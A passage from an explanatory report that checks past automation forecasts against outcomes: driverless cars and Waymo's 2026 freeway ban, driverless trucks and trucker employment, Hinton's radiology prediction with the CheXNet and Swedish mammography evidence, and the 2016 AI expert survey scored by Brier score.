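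Other promises were bolder. Tesla planned to have a car drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In September of that year its chief executive, Elon Musk, was saying that people were two years away from "sleeping in our cars" (Fortune, 2017). The same article quoted Kyle Vogt, the head of General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, who said GM had built the first mass-producible car "designed to operate without a driver", but admitted that it still needed better self-driving software.

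By the end of 2019, most of these predictions had failed. Legally Sociable's *Eleven years in, self-driving cars are still a ways off* (2019) quotes a list of failures: GM had promised a robot taxi service for 2019 but postponed it indefinitely, Nissan had aimed for 2020 but stopped talking about it, and Musk's car had never driven itself across the country. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles".

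The journalists reported the companies' promises fairly accurately but mistakenly treated them as forecasts. A company that is raising money or trying to hire engineers has good reason to name an early year, and a dozen companies may name the same year only because none of them wants to look slower than the rest.

### Right about assistance, wrong about drivers

The forecast was very probably right by Business Insider's own definition. Buyers worldwide bought more than 300 million new cars between 2016 and 2020, so reaching ten million required only about one in 30 to have combined steering and speed control. By 2020 Toyota, Honda and Nissan were putting such systems into ordinary family cars. A commenter on *Fun Friday* (2016), a post on the investment blog AVC, expected Tesla to supply two million of the ten. That was too high, because Tesla had built about a million cars by March 2020,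 but the large manufacturers sold far more cars than Tesla did. The forecast gap is therefore about zero and may be slightly negative. This is an estimate from sales, not a count, and a reader could still reject it by arguing that keeping hands on the wheel is more than "limited" interaction.

If "self-driving" means driverless, the forecast failed almost completely. Streetsblog USA put the number of such cars at the end of 2020 at zero. That was slightly too low, because in October Waymo had begun offering rides in the suburbs of Phoenix with no one behind the wheel. The school magazine Scholastic calls this the first fully autonomous taxi service in the world. But the cars were few and stayed in a small area. A year earlier, Waymo's driverless zone had covered only about 50 square miles, according to Inverse (2019).

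Six years later, the total is still far below ten million. Waymo's software recall in 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles. Even if all other operators in the world together had 20 times as many, the total would be below 1 percent of the forecast. The forecast of ten million driverless cars was therefore at least six years early, and the gap will probably grow much longer. The Guardian's forecast was also at least six years early for anyone who lives outside a taxi company's operating area, and if S&P Global Mobility is right about 2035, it will turn out to have been more than 15 years early.

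Disappointment with self-driving cars also led to bad forecasts. *There's No Such Thing as Self-Driving Cars, Not Yet Anyway*, published in August 2020, called a fully autonomous future unlikely "in our lifetimes". Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix two months later.

### Why the last step took so long

An Autoblog headline (2021) put Waymo 99 percent of the way to self-driving cars and called the last 1 percent the hardest. The percentages are figurative, but the remaining work is hard. Most driving is repetitive, and a system can learn the common situations fairly quickly. The rest consists of a huge number of situations that each come up very rarely. *Driverless Cars Stall*, a review of the industry's troubles in 2019, describes the dangerous cases in cities as so varied and rare that engineers had not worked out how to build models that could handle them. Bryan Salesky's company,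 Argo AI, which closed in 2022, was developing Ford's system. He told Scholastic that the system's sensors could already identify the objects in a street and that "the hard part is anticipating what they're going to do next".

People face strange situations too, but can usually reason through them. Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* says that most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours and can then, with a little effort, drive anywhere, whereas Waymo's cars had practised for more than ten million miles and still could not do the same.

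Proving that a car is safe takes even more miles than teaching it. American roads see a little more than one death for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet of driverless cars were about as deadly as that, then

chance of no deaths in N miles = e^(−N / 100 million)

A company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before it could say, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of going that far without one. Ten million miles is a thirtieth of that distance. A major change to the software also reopens the question, because the old system drove the earlier miles. Companies get around this partly by counting injuries and minor crashes, which are much more common, and by testing in simulation, where the results are only as good as the simulator, as was also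 the case with OpenAI's robot hand.

Level 4 makes the task manageable by restricting where the car may go. Waymo maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, so the lanes and traffic lights are already on the car's map and the car can mainly track whatever is moving. The service therefore has to expand one area at a time, while a Level 2 feature works for every buyer on the day the car is delivered.

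The cars also need human support. When a Waymo's software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to a staff member, who answers or suggests a path but does not steer. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that the requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Developing self-driving cars is expensive. Autoblog reports that Waymo raised $5.7 billion from outside investors in about a year, on top of what its owner Alphabet had already spent, and several rivals could not keep up. Uber gave up, and so did GM, which stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

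### Waymo and the freeway work zones

Several of these obstacles combined in Waymo's trouble with road works in 2026. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, and that the company stopped freeway rides, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and made corrections. Freeway service returned in late July.

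On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety and barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

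Waymo said that the incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. The regulator was worried because the fault had come back after the company reported fixing it. Work zones make freeways harder than people expected of roads with no crossings or pedestrians, because the lanes change overnight and the map is then wrong where people are on foot beside fast traffic. Every car that runs the software can make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who made it would endanger only one site. The shared software is also why the regulator could stop the entire fleet with one order. The ban lasts until Waymo can show that its cars recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond properly.

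### Half a million rides a week

Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in November 2026, even without using freeways. In September it had opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. That brought its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). At first the company admitted people gradually from a waiting list. From 14 October, anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and order a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

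The service still expands area by area. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The added area is about five times the size of its whole driverless zone in 2019, but a small part of the country.

California provides most of Waymo's business. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half of the miles its cars drove had no passenger. Human taxi drivers also drive many miles between fares, but the empty miles make it harder for Waymo to recover the cost of its cars, and they add to traffic.

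China has the other large fleets. Baidu said its service, Apollo Go, had reached a peak of more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, which was about as many as Waymo was providing at the time.

The best safety evidence comes from a 2025 study of injuries on ordinary streets. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a driver with estimates for human drivers in the same places, and found about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo stands to gain from the result, but a generous choice of benchmark alone can't explain so large a difference. The miles were driven before public freeway service began, so they provide no evidence about work zones at 65 miles an hour.

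People in a few cities now ride every day in the kind of self-driving car that the headlines of 2015 described. But Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, and Waymo's half million a week make up less than 0.1% of the total.

### Every trucker in America

The 1.7 million in the trucking headline was the total number of truckers in the United States. The newspaper's story, which the trade publication Transport Topics reprinted as *Robots Could Replace 1.7 Million American Truckers in the Next Decade*, does not estimate how many drivers would lose their jobs or when. Its main forecast, which it attributes to analysts and people in the industry, is that trucks might be steering themselves on American roads within ten years. The headline went beyond the article by combining the date for the first self-driving trucks with the size of the whole occupation.

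TheJobNetwork's *Why Robots Might Soon Replace Truck Drivers* changed the meaning of the 1.7 million figure again. It put the total number of drivers at 3.5 million and said that 1.7 million of them "might be out of a job" within ten years, which made the figure look like a calculated estimate that robots would replace about half of all truck drivers.

The executives in the original story had a commercial interest in their predictions. Lior Ron, a founder of the self-driving truck company Otto, said that within the next few years a driver might be able to sleep in the back while the truck drove. Josh Switkes of Peloton, whose software linked trucks into close convoys, promised convoys on American roads within a year and deliveries to customers "in volume". Uber had bought Otto the month before the story appeared, and in December 2020 it handed its self-driving division to Aurora, another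 start-up.

Trucks seemed well suited to automation because they spend most of their time on highways and drivers' pay makes up about a third of the industry's costs. But Scott Spindola, a trucker in the story, had just spent 20 minutes manoeuvring around a port to attach a trailer frame and collect a container, and he doubted that a machine could handle all the manoeuvring. Ron's plan was partly consistent with that doubt, since it left human drivers to take the trucks to and from the highway.

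### Empty cabs in Texas

Aurora's chief executive is Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project and hoped his sons would never need to learn to drive. In 2025 the company launched what its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls the first driverless commercial trucking on American public roads. It started between Dallas and Houston, then added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, which a human driver can barely complete in one day. Trucking Dive reported that Aurora had five driverless trucks at that point.

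A truck described as "driverless" may still have an observer in the cab. Aurora had kept one at a business partner's request, and its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promised that a new type of truck would run without one. Aurora launched that truck in July 2026, and its manufacturing partner was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that by October some of the self-driving trucks in Texas had no backup driver. Kodiak, a competitor, still had an observer aboard between Dallas and Houston and planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

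*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered only 440,000 miles by June 2026. One long-haul driver, at about 100,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in four or five years. It is also far too little to prove anything about fatal crashes. Aurora has an agreement for 500 trucks with the carrier Hirschbach and said in July that it could put hundreds on the road within the year. If each truck did the work of two drivers, because it needs no sleep, 1,000 of them would replace about 0.1 percent of the 1.7 million drivers.

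The number of heavy-truck drivers employed in the US instead rose by about a fifth, from about 1.7 million in May 2016 to a little over two million in May 2024. These Bureau of Labor Statistics figures leave out the self-employed. In April 2016, five months before the headline, the trucking industry estimated that it would have to hire 890,000 new drivers over the next decade, according to Stanford Law School's *Autonomous Tech Could Make Driving Semi-Trucks Even Less Fun* (2016).

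### The decade that ended on 25 September 2026

The Los Angeles Times headline was dated 25 September 2016, according to Goodhall, in *Beware the robo truckers*, so its ten years have run out. The parts of the story had very different fates:

| Claim in 2016 | Due | What happened | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked convoys, delivered "in volume" | 2017 | Not on that scale | At least +9 years |
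| A truck that drives while its driver sleeps | About 2018 to 2021 | Trucks that need no driver, on a few routes, in 2025 or 2026 | About +4 to +8 years |
| Trucks with no hands at the wheel on US roads | 2026 | 2025 with an observer, 2026 with an empty cab | −1 to 0 years |
| 1.7 million truckers replaced | 2026 | More truckers than in 2016 at the last count | At least 0, and growing |

The third row is the article's own forecast, which was right and, if anything, a little cautious. That is unusual among the claims about physical machines, perhaps because the analysts and executives looked ten years ahead instead of the two or three that a company promises when it is looking for customers.

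The last gap will certainly be positive, and a fleet of a few hundred trucks gives no reason to expect a short one. The change may not come through layoffs, though. In 2016, annual turnover in long-haul trucking was above 90 percent. An industry with turnover that high can shrink by hiring fewer people, as the software companies did with their junior engineers, and the 600-mile run to El Paso was already hard to staff.

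## The prediction that radiologists would soon be replaced

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to a fuller version of his words on the teaching site MRI Questions, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would "do better than radiologists" within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

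Many later stories kept the five years and dropped the ten. Hinton's deadline was therefore 2021 or 2026, and both years have now come.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. For the advice to be sound, much more had to be true. An American doctor trains for about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, and may then work for another thirty. Even if software read scans better than people, this training would be pointless only if hospitals also stopped needing radiologists. One person who was in college in 2016 was in the second year of specialist training by October 2024, when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics, and wrote about the failed prediction in The New Republic.

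### "Better than radiologists"

In November 2017 researchers at Stanford University seemed to have met Hinton's first deadline four years early. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher on the team, asked in a tweet, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" and announced that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists" (reprinted in BigDATAwire, 2017). The next day Kubota (2017) repeated the claim for the university's news service in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*. Slashdot's *Stanford Trains AI To Diagnose Pneumonia Better Than a Radiologist* (2017) followed a day later. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers' algorithm diagnoses pneumonia better than doctors* (2017), the study's lead author, Pranav Rajpurkar, said, "We no longer need to rely on experts."

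*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind these headlines, used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The group that released the collection had labelled each X-ray with up to 14 conditions by running a program over the reports radiologists wrote at the time; nobody looked at the images to label them. The Stanford team trained a 121-layer network to estimate how likely an X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, was to be labelled "pneumonia".

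Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, then read 420 of the X-rays independently. The researchers had no laboratory result or second scan to establish who really had pneumonia. They could only compare each radiologist's answers with those of the others, and compare the network's answers with the radiologists'. Their measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

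Suppose one radiologist marks pneumonia on 10 of 100 X-rays. A colleague also marks 10, but only 4 are the same. Measured against the first radiologist, the colleague has 4 hits, 6 false alarms and 6 misses, so the score is 8 / 20, or 0.40. Perfect agreement would score 1. The formula leaves out the 84 X-rays that both radiologists marked clear, because counting agreement on healthy lungs would give everyone a high score.

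CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387. But the best of them, the only specialist in chest imaging, scored 0.442, while the other three averaged about 0.37. "Better than radiologists" was therefore true of the group's average but not of its chest specialist. All these scores are close to the 0.40 in the invented example, so the experts often disagreed.

The radiologists also worked under unusual restrictions. Like the network, they did not see the patient's history, earlier X-rays or a side view, and up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses require a side view. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that the test probably underestimated what radiologists can do.

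Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who also does AI research, objected to the word "diagnose". According to Practical Patient Care, he thought the claim in the paper was scrupulously limited to detecting pneumonia on X-rays, and he blamed Ng's tweet and the journalists who repeated it. Diagnosis also involves considering fever, cough and blood tests. Oakden-Rayner was right about the paper but somewhat lenient on Stanford, whose own news service put "diagnosing" in its headline. Much of the exaggeration came before any coverage by outside journalists, as it did in the health news that Sumner and colleagues studied.

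### Labels that were often wrong

Oakden-Rayner's more serious criticism concerned the training data. In January 2018 he joined several of CheXNet's authors in an online discussion, which Gichoya and Borstelmann summarised in *Will the computer see you now?* He had examined several hundred of the X-rays and judged that only 30 to 40 percent of the pneumonia labels matched the image. His later paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), gives higher figures: 60 percent correct under a permissive rule and 50 percent under a clinical one.

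The collection's creators had put the accuracy of their text-reading program above 90 percent. Labeling errors arise partly because a radiologist's report is written for another doctor and often leaves out what that doctor already knows. For a patient in intensive care, the report may mention only "stable lines and tubes", and a program can easily label the X-ray normal although the lungs are in a terrible state. The categories also overlap. "Consolidation" means something has filled the air spaces of the lung, and pneumonia is one of several possible causes, so the same cloudy patch could get either label.

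Most of the X-rays labeled as showing pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, also showed the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network could score well by learning to find tubes, but it would then be useless for untreated patients.

The Stanford team answered one point well. Radiologists had labelled the 420 test X-rays by looking at the images, so mistakes by the text-reading program could not directly inflate CheXNet's score. The first version of the paper compared the network and each radiologist with the majority vote of three radiologists, but the team used F1 scores instead in the later version. Gichoya and Borstelmann write that the earlier comparison was unfair to the humans, and that Oakden-Rayner praised the team for correcting it. He still had doubts about what the network had learned.

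A successor to CheXNet did better than radiologists on one of the 14 conditions and worse on three, with no significant difference on the other ten. It read 420 X-rays in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening now provides much better evidence of what AI can do, and it suits AI unusually well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and that each radiologist reads hundreds a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

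In a Swedish trial, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and their colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the three analyses of the trial:

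| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that appear between screenings are the hardest test, because they include those the readers missed. There were 12 percent fewer of these cancers with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the data were consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not increase the number by more than 20 percent, and they narrowly did.

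The third row of the table makes the AI look slightly better than it is. It shows the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the first two rows, so it rises with every extra cancer found, even a slow-growing one that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. The next screening would presumably have caught some of the other extra cancers. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

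A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI alone with human readers on 115,973 screening cases. The AI found more cancers than the first human reader, 9.33 per 1,000 women compared with 7.54. It would also have called back 6.5 percent of the women for more tests, compared with 5.5 percent, or roughly ten more women for every two extra cancers found.

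### Most departments have AI, but few save time

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three quarters of all medical AI devices, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. In CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, radiologists describe using it to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and help summarise reports.

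Every radiology department in Britain replied to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three quarters use AI, and more than half use it to help interpret images. Of those, nearly three quarters say it has had no effect on their workload.

Curtis Langlotz, one of CheXNet's authors, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check everything the software has marked and work out which marks are false. The Swedish trial saved time by removing the second reader from most mammograms, which isn't possible in a hospital where only one radiologist reads each scan.

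Wide use does not show that a tool works. In 1998 the FDA approved an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the government's Medicare insurance soon began paying radiologists extra to use it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But researchers who studied seven clinics that had adopted such software found that doctors did 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

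### More radiologists, and better paid

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business. One hospital proves little, but national figures also indicate strong demand for radiologists. Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and that vacancy rates had never been higher. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by another 26 percent over 30 years.

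Radiologists' average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third in the same decade, so the real increase was modest. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) gives $571,000 for May 2026, though that figure may come from a different survey.

Over the past five years, the number of radiologists in Britain has grown by about 21 percent (3.9 percent a year), while the number of complex scans has grown by about 33 percent (5.9 percent a year). The Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortage at 32 percent, or 2,313 full-time consultants. The college represents radiologists and measures the shortage against the staffing it considers safe, so the figure is not a count of vacant posts. A lack of money led 38 percent of departments to freeze hiring in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. A young British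 radiologist could therefore have trouble finding a post despite the shortage, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What else the job involves

Hinton described radiology as if it consisted of looking at pictures. A study of three hospitals in 2012, which Mousa cites, found that staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except interpret images, which is a fair reason not to rely on such an old study.

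The software also covers only part of the reading. Most models do one task on one type of scan, such as detecting nodules on chest scans, and about 60 percent of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to read an ordinary day's scans.

Models often do worse in a hospital they were not trained in, where the scanners, patients and staff habits are different. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. Of the models whose number of test sites was reported in 2024, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the metal makes bright streaks in the image.

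Law and insurance keep a doctor involved even when the software is good. The FDA lets a company sell an assistive tool if it matches tools already on the market and a physician reads the scan and signs the report. A tool that works without a physician must meet a much stricter standard and show that it rejects images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, is one of the few to have passed. Malpractice insurers are even more cautious, because one fault in a program could harm thousands of patients. Some of their contracts cover only readings that a licensed physician has checked, and one insurer offers a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

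Faster reading can also create more work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at one hospital in Vancouver rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors got their results sooner and ordered more scans, and in the United States the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. If AI had taken over all image reading in 2000, and the other 64 percent of the work had grown in step with the number of scans, radiologists would have been about as busy in 2008 as in 2000 (0.64 × 1.6 = 1.02).

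### Is replacement only late?

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", as The Decoder quotes him.

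His defence fits the prediction, which was about who would "do better", but not the advice to stop training radiologists. Even if AI makes radiologists more efficient, hospitals still have to train them, and following that advice in 2016 would have made today's shortage worse.

Some hospital executives think the replacement could begin now. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." In a reply published by AuntMinnie, a company that sells radiology software argued that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. Both have a financial interest, since Katz's hospitals pay radiologists and the company sells software to them.

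Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim by David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital group. He said that when a low-risk patient has "an essentially negative scan", AI reads it correctly 99.97 percent of the time. The figure covers only scans with nothing wrong on them, so a program that called every scan normal would score 100 percent. To let AI work alone, a hospital would also need to know how often it misses disease that a scan shows.

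If the law allowed it, whether AI would cut jobs would depend heavily on how much of radiologists' work is reading scans. Suppose AI reduced the reading work for every scan in Britain by 44 percent, as it did in the Swedish trial. If reading takes 36 percent of radiologists' time, their total work would fall by about 16 percent, and Britain, which has 68 percent of the radiologists it needs, would still be short by about a fifth. If they did nothing but read, their work would fall by 44 percent, and Britain would have more radiologists than it needed until demand caught up. Radiologists who read scans from home all day therefore have more reason to worry than those who spend half the day with patients and colleagues.

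Hinton's prediction about capability came true for mammograms by 2026 at the latest, a gap of at most five years from his first date and none from his second. It had not come true for the full range of scans by late 2025, when Mousa was writing. His advice implied that hospitals would need few new radiologists by 2021 or 2026. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2026, so that gap is at least five years from the first date and at least zero from the second, and it is growing. Frey and Osborne's table, despite its faults, had listed physicians among the occupations least likely to be automated.

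A reader of the headlines about CheXNet might have expected that within a few years, computers would routinely diagnose pneumonia from X-rays without a radiologist. If that meant between 2018 and 2022, the forecast is at least four to eight years late. Such use could still begin suddenly, because new rules or insurance contracts would take effect much faster than hospitals can train doctors.

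## The researcher survey reported as machines beating us at everything by 2060

In the same year that Hinton gave his opinion, a team from Oxford, Yale and the research project AI Impacts asked hundreds of other researchers when machines would overtake people. News outlets around the world printed the predicted dates in mid-2017.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who replied gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Counting from 2016, that gives 2061, which headline writers rounded to 2060.

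Press reports often omitted the 50 percent chance or mentioned it only after the main claim. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* gives it in the text but not the headline. AI Business opened by saying that AI "will be able to beat we humans at everything by 2060" and mentioned the odds a few sentences later. The British radio station LBC (2017) wrote that in less than 50 years AI "will be able to beat humans at everything we do". A list of coverage kept by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, includes Nature World News's *AI to Beat Humans in 2060, But Elon Musk Believes it Can by 2030*. A 50 percent chance by 2061 leaves a 50 percent chance of a later date or none at all, so these outlets presented an even chance as something that would happen. The paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

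### Forty-five years or 122

The 45-year figure came from a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team asked a smaller group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. That group's average forecast did not reach a 50 percent chance until 2138, 122 years after the survey.

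An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations therefore can't be later than the date for tasks, yet the respondents put it 77 years later.

The earlier questions probably explain much of the difference. Before people in the smaller group were asked about all occupations, they had to give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and give a date for that. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations.

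The form of the question also affected the answers. When respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, the median person gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 40 years. When others were given a year and asked for a probability, the median person put the chance within 40 years at only 30 percent. The figure of 45 years is less certain than it looks because it also depends on how the paper combines these answers. The paper averages the two forms, and it fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging of the curves require judgement.

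It is hard to say which wording better captured what the researchers believed. Thinking about a surgeon or a salesperson may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task". But people who have just named the job they think is hardest to automate may give too late a date for everything else. Many respondents had evidently not worked out a consistent view, since the median estimate for automating AI research was 50 years, ten years longer than for "every task", which includes AI research.

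The paper's abstract gives both numbers in one sentence (with 122 rounded to 120), but the headlines used the smaller one. Tech Republic reported both, according to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, a list of 23 stories and posts about the survey. InsideHook wrote that machines had a 50 percent chance of outperforming people "in nearly every job within 45 years", but the survey's figure for jobs was 122 years.

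The 2060 headline can't be judged yet. Under the 30 percent test that Kott and Perconti describe, it would count as correct if machines surpassed people at everything any time from late 2047 to 2074. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, at the edge of that range and 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. That date was then 24 years away, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers were learning from real progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

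### A forecast about Go that had not failed

InsideHook and Robotics Law Journal (2017) both told readers that one of the survey's predictions had already proved wrong, because the experts had expected AI to beat people at Go in about 2027 and DeepMind's AlphaGo had already done so. Both also dated the survey to 2015, but it ran in May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, and its question about Go mentioned both AlphaGo and Lee.

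The survey asked when a program could beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The question included estimates that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million. Even AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 4.9 million games, about 100 times Lee's estimated total. The paper's table puts this milestone at about 2034. According to AI Impacts, ZDNet explained the limit on training games correctly.

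### How to score 32 forecasts

Go was one of 32 narrow tasks in the survey, and each respondent estimated when four of them, chosen at random, would become feasible. On average, respondents expected 20 of the 32 to become feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The survey defined a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than ...", whether or not the lab chose to.

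Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers as of February 2023. He used the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts that come with probabilities:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, Levermore counted the researchers as giving a 90 percent chance that a program could win the World Series of Poker by then. It could, so the penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. They gave 50 percent to beating the best StarCraft players, which he judged had not happened, so the penalty is 0.25. They gave 10 percent to writing simple Python programs, which had happened, so the penalty is 0.81. The average for these three survey tasks is 0.36. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25.

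For all 32 tasks, the penalties add up as follows:

| Chance given | Happened? | Number of tasks | Penalty for each | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 3 yes, 4 no | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 10% | Yes | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 10% | No | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Dividing the total, 6.80, by 32 gives a score of 0.21. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to take two thirds as long. He concluded that they had done a fairly good job.

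The researchers predicted the overall pace well, but their score is weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 28 percent chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.216, and the researchers scored 0.213. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks and got a much worse 0.31, but that was a single shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

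More than 70 percent of the total penalty comes from six tasks that AI achieved despite a 10 percent forecast. These were writing Python, transcribing speech, answering two kinds of difficult question, explaining a program's moves in a game, and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. Levermore's method exaggerates these errors because he rounded each forecast down to 10, 50 or 90 percent. A task given a 10 percent chance within five years and a 50 percent chance within ten counted as 10 percent, although the researchers would presumably have given a slightly higher figure.

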